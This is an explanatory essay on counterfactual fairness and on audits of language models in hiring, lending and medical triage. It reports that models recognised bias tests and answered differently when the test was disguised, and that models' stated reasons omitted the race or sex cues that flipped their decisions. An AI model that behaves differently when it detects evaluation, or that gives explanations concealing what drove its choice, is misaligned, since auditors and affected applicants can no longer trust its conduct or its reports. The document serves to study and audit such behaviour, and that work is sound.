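To see why the lottery result holds, suppose the highest chance of admission for any applicant is 90%. If the applicants with that chance had belonged to the other group, they might have had any of a range of scores, and fairness requires their average chance across those scores to be 90% too. Since nobody's chance is above 90%, the chance must be exactly 90% at each of those scores. If they could have had any score in the other group, everyone in that group has a 90% chance. The same reasoning in the other direction gives everyone in the first group a 90% chance as well.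 If the college also knew applicants' ages, and race didn't affect age, it could admit people by age but still not by test score.

The argument fails if changing race would shift everyone's score by the same known amount, because each applicant then has only one possible counterfactual score. This is true of the invented lender, which can satisfy full counterfactual fairness by setting group 1's cutoff 0.5 points higher, or the path-specific version by setting it δ higher. The law-school model that subtracted the average effects of race and sex also assumes constant shifts. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such shifts to be rare, since race probably affects people's scores differently.

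The broader theorem covers the less extreme cases. For most of these causal definitions and almost every distribution of applicants, any policy that satisfies the definition has an alternative that everyone who wants more graduates and doesn't object to diversity would prefer. The definitions can still be useful for detecting how A affects a decision, but this result is a strong reason not to adopt them as rules without first checking who gains and who loses.

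Silva discusses a related problem in lending. Suppose customers avoid a business because of its owner's ethnicity, so the owner is more likely to default. A counterfactually fair prediction also considers how the business would do if its owner belonged to another group. But the owner still has to repay the loan while customers are avoiding the business, and could end up in debt. Silva suggests sharing the risk, for example through public funds or tax incentives for banks, instead of leaving it all with the borrower.

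### When the causal model is wrong or unknown

Every counterfactual so far relies on a causal model, which may leave out hidden factors. Suppose A causes only 0.3 points of the lender's 0.5-point gap, and the other 0.2 is due to the region applicants' families came from, which affects both their group and their score. The applicant would then have scored 0.6 in group 1, not 0.8, and a lender that set group 1's cutoff 0.5 points higher would overcorrect.

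Whether those 0.2 points matter morally is a separate question. Kusner and colleagues suggest that causes of a protected attribute, such as a mother's race, should usually be protected too. Silva stresses that the definition doesn't require this but leaves it as a value judgement.

Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, developed a way to test how much hidden factors could matter. They build a predictor that is fair if the unexplained parts of each student's earlier grades and exam score are unrelated. They then assume that these parts have a correlation of p, recompute what each student's results would have been if they were of a different race, and measure the average squared change in the predictions. By increasing p, a checker can find how strong the correlation would have to be to cause unacceptable unfairness,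 and ask experts whether a correlation that strong is plausible.

They tried this on the law-school data and on a 2014 survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service, where the task was to predict employees' health from their satisfaction with their job, managers and organisation. Unfairness rose as the hidden links got stronger, but it stayed lower than in two ordinary models, one with race as an input and one without.

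This is less reassuring than it sounds. The researchers scored the ordinary models by how far their predictions were from the fair predictor's, not by changing anyone's race, so the comparison isn't like for like. Their experiments also covered only hidden links among features. Such links do no harm in a purely linear model, because the parts of the scores that the fit doesn't explain still depend only on background factors. The experiments didn't cover a hidden cause of both race and the scores, like region in the lending example, which could do much more damage.

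Sometimes the checker doesn't know which features affect which. *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (2022) addressed the case where some of this is known. More recent methods try to learn the possible causal graphs from the data and report how much the answer varies between them. Valério et al. (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, resample the data many times, run an algorithm that searches for causal graphs on each sample, and calculate confidence intervals for their measures of unfairness across all the graphs that fit. Their method assumes there are no hidden variables.

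*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) uses a search algorithm that allows for hidden common causes. For each candidate graph, it finds which values of a fairness measure are compatible with the data, and it reports a range. With enough data, the range should contain the true value, but it can still be too wide to settle a case. If the lender's checker permits effects through qualification and δ is known only to be between 0 and 0.5, the applicant's score in group 1 could be from 0.3 to 0.8. With a cutoff of 0.5, the checker can't determine whether she would have got the loan.

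### Can we change someone's race and nothing else?

Some critics think better causal models can't solve the problem, because the counterfactual makes no sense. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, make this argument mainly about sex and extend it to race. They object to *modularity*, the assumption that we can change one part of a causal model while the other parts keep working as before. A diagram with an arrow from sex to career plans treats sex as a trait that exists on its own and then produces those plans.

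They use Catholicism as an analogy. Attending Sunday Mass and believing in the resurrection are part of what Catholicism is. Philosophers call them constitutive of the religion, just as two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom constitute a water molecule and don't cause it. A diagram could instead show being Catholic as the cause of these practices and beliefs. If that diagram were modular, we could replace Sunday Mass with Saturday synagogue services for every Catholic, and Catholicism would otherwise stay the same. But the religion would change if Mass were no longer part of it, even though one Catholic can skip Mass without changing it.

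Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think sex works the same way. Part of what it means to be a man in our society is that people associate men with fields such as mathematics. If we hold choice of department fixed and change only sex, we are trying to separate sex from some of what gives it its social meaning. They would prefer diagrams of what constitutes a social group, so that people can argue about which of those meanings it is wrong to act on.

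This objection applies especially to path-specific fairness, which requires changing a person's group while holding some of its consequences fixed. Full counterfactual fairness holds none of them fixed, but it requires specifying a whole alternative life. Anthis and Veitch, who defend counterfactual fairness, describe Bob, a Black defendant whom a court considers high-risk. If Bob were white, would he have been born to white parents, or would his own parents have been born to white parents? Would he have grown up in the same mostly Black neighbourhood? They don't try to answer these questions.

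Kusner and colleagues reply that an intervention on race at a particular time can be shorthand for many smaller changes, each of which might be possible even if nobody could make them all at once. They consider it counterproductive to deny that race can be a cause, because claims of unfairness depend on plausible causal chains from race to what happens to people.

Fixing the time makes the question more precise, and the answer depends on the time chosen. Suppose that μ and δ are both 0.25, that the gap in qualification comes from people's upbringing, and that the measurement bias comes from how credit bureaus record payments. The applicant has three possible counterfactual scores:

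| When her group changes | Her score |
|---|---|
| At birth | 0.8 |
| When credit bureaus start recording her payments | 0.55 |
| When the lender opens her file | 0.3 |

The times correspond to different complaints, about society, the credit bureaus and the lender. But choosing a time doesn't fully answer Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection, because we still have to assume that her group could change at that moment while her earlier life stayed the same.

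Another reply is to change what the decision-maker *believes* about someone's race. Nilforoshan and colleagues note that researchers can do this by changing the name on a job application or hiding a person's appearance. Kilbertus and colleagues similarly recommend intervening on proxies such as names, because proxies are much easier to define and change than race.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think that most interpretations of such experiments make the same mistake about what race and sex are. But whatever we conclude about race as a cause, a lender that approves an application under one name and refuses an identical one under another has treated the two differently. The more serious limitation for a checker is that these experiments can't detect bias already in the applicant's score. Changing the lender's belief about her group can reveal a direct effect, α, but her score stays at 0.3.

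## Changing the inputs and watching the model

Experiments that change only a name are easier to run on a model than on people. In the best-known study of employers, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent out fictitious résumés, and those with typically white names got 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names. An employer who received the same résumé under two names might notice, so researchers usually compare averages across many employers. A model that keeps no memory between runs can assess the same application under both names, and the checker can see which decisions change.

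In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), Gao, Jiang and Yan did this with 14 language models, which are AI systems that read and write ordinary text. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of job applications that differed only in the candidate's name. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, accepted only the white-sounding name in 953 pairs and only the Black-sounding name in 443. It gave both names the same answer in all the other pairs, so the gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points. McNemar's test checks whether the flips could plausibly split this unevenly by chance:

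(|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) ≈ 186

If names made no difference, this figure would average about 1.

### The attribute, a signal of it, or all its proxies

The checker can change the protected attribute itself, a signal of it such as a name, or its proxies. Suppose a woman with a high income and card W applies to the lender whose model uses only income and loyalty card. The model gives her about a 55% chance of a loan.

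| Change to her application | New chance of a loan |
|---|---|
| Sex, from woman to man | 55% |
| Card, from W to M | 65% |
| Card, from W to M, and income, from high to low | 45% |

The first change confirms that sex is not an input but shows nothing about proxies. The second shows that the model uses the card. The third gives her the income and card of a typical man in this town, and her chances fall. So the result of swapping "all the proxies" depends on whether the checker counts income as one.

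Giving every woman card M would also overstate the card's average effect, because some women have it already. If the checker replaces each woman's card with one drawn at random from the men's cards, women's approval rate rises by 8 points on average, the same as the gap found earlier at each income level.

A name swap tests whether the model reacts to a person's apparent group. But *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) points out that names suggest social class as well as race. A difference in decisions between names may therefore not be due to race alone. If there is no difference, the model may not have associated those names with a group.

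Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, resets all the listed attributes and proxies to the values of the favoured group, scores the applicant again and flags any decision that changes for review. This takes two queries per applicant. On American census records, where the reset features were sex, race and an age marker, reviewing the 5% of decisions selected by this method would have found 55% of the people whom those features had harmed. Barach defined harm by the same reset, which makes the 55% figure less impressive than it sounds.

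An earlier version of the method ranked decisions by the share of the score that came from protected features. It did worse than chance at finding the decisions that flipped, because an applicant far below the cutoff can lose many points to those features but would have been rejected without them too. The method also misses proxies that aren't on the list. Correcting the flagged decisions narrowed the gap between groups but didn't close it, because features that Barach had classed as merit were correlated with group membership.

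### Applicants who could not exist

Changing one detail and leaving the rest alone can produce applications that no real person would submit. If a checker changes an applicant's neighbourhood but leaves the old landlord and school in the file, the mismatch may affect the model's decision.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to propose features that might affect decisions, then to rewrite applications with each feature added or removed. They tested seven other models on hiring, loans and university admissions. One rewritten loan application gave a man called Miguel Garcia a Hindu religious affiliation. A quality check discarded 42% of the proposed features because the rewrites also changed something else, though some flawed rewrites may have passed.

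*PopResume* avoids some of these mismatches by building résumés from US population statistics, so that names, addresses, education and work histories occur together about as often as they do in reality. It then separates the effect that passes through qualifications from the effect that passes through name and address.

Models can also detect that a test is artificial. Vohra and Ravikiran asked five models to rank four identical applications under names suggesting four different races, and allowed ties. The models tied them every time. They also tied every set in which the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, and when asked the purpose of these requests, they usually identified a test of fairness or bias. The ties are therefore weak evidence of how the models would treat names in ordinary use. To disguise the test, the researchers varied the quality of the applications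 and balanced the names so that each race appeared equally often at each level of quality. Unprompted, the models then identified it as a fairness test only 2% of the time.

### When the application is free text

A language model can use anything in the text it reads, including the applicant's spelling, tone and choice of words, whereas a conventional credit model has a fixed list of inputs. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites research in which models made racist decisions based on dialect alone, and other research in which the prose of résumés still revealed people's demographic identity after identifying details were removed.

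Ordinary résumé details can also act as proxies. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymous résumés. The models favoured candidates linked to Howard or Morehouse, both historically Black institutions, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory.

Holding the whole text fixed doesn't help, because a model that sees only the text will then always pass. Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, recommend first deciding which factors can justify treating people differently and which are morally arbitrary. This step is necessary, but nobody can list in advance everything a text might reveal. When Arcuschin and colleagues tested models on loan applications, two models approved applications with a formal tone 3 to 4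 percentage points more often. A checker might not have thought to ask whether tone was a permitted feature. They therefore treat each effect they find as a reason to investigate further, not as proof of discrimination.

### How much reliance the evidence supports

Some features should change decisions. At the invented lender, income changes an applicant's chance of a loan by 20 percentage points and the card changes it by 10. Only income predicts repayment, so the card's effect needs explaining even though it is smaller.

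*Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) describes a test that makes this comparison. Four language models had to choose which of two simulated patients to treat first. In the main version, 12 numbers with clinical-sounding names described each patient. Eight always helped determine the patient's true risk. The other four were proxies, which tended to be higher in one of two hidden groups. The groups stood for a protected attribute such as race, which the prompt never mentioned. The researchers wrote the formula for true risk, so they could set exactly how much the proxies predicted it. The prompt included 80 other patients with their risk scores, from which the model could try to work out the pattern.

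For one patient in each pair, Wu and Xiao switched the four proxies between the values that patient would have had in each group, and left everything else alone:

reliance = P(model picks the patient | proxies as in group 1) − P(model picks the patient | proxies as in group 0)

They averaged this over 99 pairs and showed each pair in both orders, so that a preference for the patient listed first would cancel out. They then made the same switch for a reference learner, a Bayesian linear regression fitted to the same 80 patients. The results, in percentage points, were:

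| Who ranks the patients | Reliance when proxies predict nothing | Reliance when proxies predict strongly |
|---|---|---|
| Reference learner | 0 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21 | 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24 | 21 |
| Qwen3.7-max | 25 | 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29 | 32 |

In the last column, the proxies account for about a third of the variation in true risk. The researchers also tested two levels in between and fitted a line relating each model's reliance to the learner's. A slope of 1 would mean the model adjusted to the evidence as much as the learner did, and a slope of 0 would mean it didn't adjust at all. The average slope for Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen was 0.05, and including GPT's first results didn't change it. A repeat of the GPT test gave 0.28.

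An audit that only recorded changed decisions would find DeepSeek about equally sensitive to the proxies in both columns. In the first column none of its reliance had any basis in the evidence, while in the second the amount was about right. So a changed decision does not by itself show that a model is misusing a feature. (Wu and Xiao leave open whether a use that the evidence supports would be lawful or fair.)

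The reference learner had some advantages, since it was given the formula's linear form and the noise level of the scores. When the proxies predicted nothing, it ranked 2% of the pairs wrongly, while the language models ranked 30% to 38% wrongly. Some of the language models' misplaced reliance may therefore come from a general difficulty in learning from tables of numbers. But accuracy was only weakly related to reliance across Claude's test conditions.

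### Ordered labels and unordered codes

One reason for the misplaced reliance seems to be that the models treat a higher number as a sign of greater need. Wu and Xiao tested this by dividing each proxy into four bands and labelling the bands either "level 1" to "level 4" or with arbitrary two-letter codes. Both versions contained the same information, and the proxies again predicted nothing:

| Model | Reliance with ordered levels | Reliance with arbitrary codes |
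|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6 | −1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 10.1 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3.7-max | 26.8 | 10.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 7.3 | 2.0 |

The difference was statistically significant for every model except DeepSeek. Income bands and credit tiers are also ordered and often differ between groups, so a lender could run the same check by replacing its bands with codes and seeing whether decisions change less.

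When the prompt had no example patients, renaming the proxies with social terms such as "community health index" lowered reliance by 7 to 21 points. Caution about social characteristics may not explain the drop, since a higher community health index sounds like a reason for *less* urgent treatment. With 80 examples, all four models relied on the renamed proxies too.

Wu and Xiao then tested Claude on real hospital records, asking which of two discharged patients to call first. The proxies were the patient's payer (such as a private insurer or Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes) and the source of admission. They replaced these with categories typical of patients in the other racial group with similar clinical details. The average effect across 1,200 pairs was 0.2 points (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9), compared with 1.3 points for the reference learner.

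That result is weak evidence that Claude ignored who was paying, because the realistic swaps rarely moved anyone into or out of the category for Medicaid and self-paying patients. When the researchers changed the payer from Blue Cross/Blue Shield, a private insurer, to Medicaid for every target patient, and made Medicaid predictive in the examples, Claude's choices moved by 40.3 points, while the true formula warranted 10.4. A checker therefore needs both kinds of swap, because realistic ones show the typical effect on a population but may hardly test the field that matters.

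### Audits of lending and hiring

Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, tested four small open models on 8,373 real mortgage applications from neighbourhoods with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. They paired each neighbourhood with a mostly white one of similar income in the same metropolitan area. They then changed only the neighbourhood's relative income and percentage of minority residents, both of which the prompt stated explicitly.

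Three of the models refused the minority-neighbourhood version significantly more often in most comparisons. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of applications in their original form and 34.0% with the white neighbourhood's details. Telling this model to ignore neighbourhood make-up cut its average gap from 12.0 points to 5.6, but telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1.

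The prompts contained no credit scores, which may have made the models rely more on the neighbourhood. The researchers didn't estimate how well the neighbourhood details predict repayment, so we can't say how much of the gap that evidence would support. Accuracy would be a weak excuse anyway, since refusing people because of a neighbourhood's racial make-up is redlining.

Results in hiring depend heavily on the prompt. Karvonen and Marks told every model not to discriminate, and with simple prompts the racial gaps were small. They then added the employer's name and location and a description of its culture from Meta's careers page. The gap for one model, Mistral Small, rose from 2 points to 11, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking those three for their reasoning before the answer removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also said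 to accept only the top 10% of candidates. For this test, an older Claude model replaced Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected nearly everyone. Whenever gaps appeared, they favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, even after the researchers deleted the passages about diversity from Meta's description.

Gao and colleagues found gaps in a similar direction in newer models. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, was the only model that significantly favoured white-sounding names. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3 points, and four showed no clear gap. An audit of one model therefore provides little evidence about its successor.

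Vohra and Ravikiran tested five newer models on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. In hiring, the rates at which the models shortlisted Black and white candidates differed by 0.2 percentage points. The advantage of being listed first was about as large as any group difference they measured, or larger. But they used very short prompts, and Karvonen and Marks had also found little bias with such prompts, so the result offers little reassurance to an employer who uses a long, detailed one.

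### The reasons a model gives

Reading a language model's explanations of its decisions can fail to reveal discrimination. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when they changed the candidate's apparent race and sex. The model's reasoning never mentioned race or sex. In one case, it accepted "Tamika Williams" for her long experience and transferable skills, but rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, partly because his experience was mostly in government and the military.

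Arcuschin and colleagues looked for this pattern systematically. They reported a feature only if it shifted decisions significantly and the model cited it as a reason in at most 30% of the cases where the decision flipped. In loan decisions, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, and cited religion in only 12.4% of the flipped cases. All the sex and race effects they reported favoured women or minority applicants.

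Mentioning an attribute doesn't prove that a model used it. Race came up far more often in Grok 4.1 Fast's responses than in those of the other models, but its responses on loan decisions typically described such details as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". Testing whether that was true requires swapping those details and checking whether the decision changes.

A model can also give different reasons to different groups even when its decisions are similar. In the mortgage audit, Mistral-7B refused the two versions of the applications at nearly the same rate. For New York applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods that it refused in both versions, it gave an average of 3.5 reasons for the original and 2.6 for the white-neighbourhood version. It gave "Other" as a reason for 51% of the originals and 8% of the white-neighbourhood versions. American lending rules require specific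 reasons for a refusal, and "Other" gives an applicant little to act on. Another model cited credit history more often for minority neighbourhoods, although the prompt contained no credit history.

### Looking inside the model

When researchers can see a model's internal calculations, they can test *how* a signal affects its decisions. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Karvonen and Marks averaged these over prompts about Black people and over prompts about white people. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, u, that roughly represents race inside the model. They then adjusted every activation v:

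v′ = v − (v·u − b)·u

Here v·u measures how far the activation lies along the race direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. The adjustment moves every activation to that midpoint along the race direction and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. The researchers did the same for sex.

In the four open models the researchers tested, this cut the gaps to below 2.5 points, and usually below 1. It also worked for the college résumés, although they had found the directions using a separate set of prompts unrelated to colleges. Howard and Georgetown differ in prestige as well as in who attends them, so the college swap alone could not show which difference the models were responding to. If they had been responding only to prestige, removing the race direction should have made little difference.

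The adjustment may remove more than race and sex. In the realistic setting, Gemma-3 12B's average acceptance rate rose from 53.5% to 67.0%, which seems more than closing the gaps would require. Its score on a general knowledge test fell by 3.7 points, while the other three models' scores fell by about 1 point or less.

Internal evidence might also warn of bias before it affects decisions. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) studies the mechanisms behind mortgage decisions using 1,500 pairs of prompts with typically Black and white names, and its title describes a model whose decisions look fair but whose internals are biased. If a model represents race internally but race doesn't affect any of its decisions, it isn't using race as a proxy. However, a different prompt might cause race to affect its decisions, as the company descriptions did in hiring. Karvonen and Marks looked for internal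 signs that could predict which models would become biased in this way. They saw a suggestive pattern but had too few models to draw a firm conclusion.
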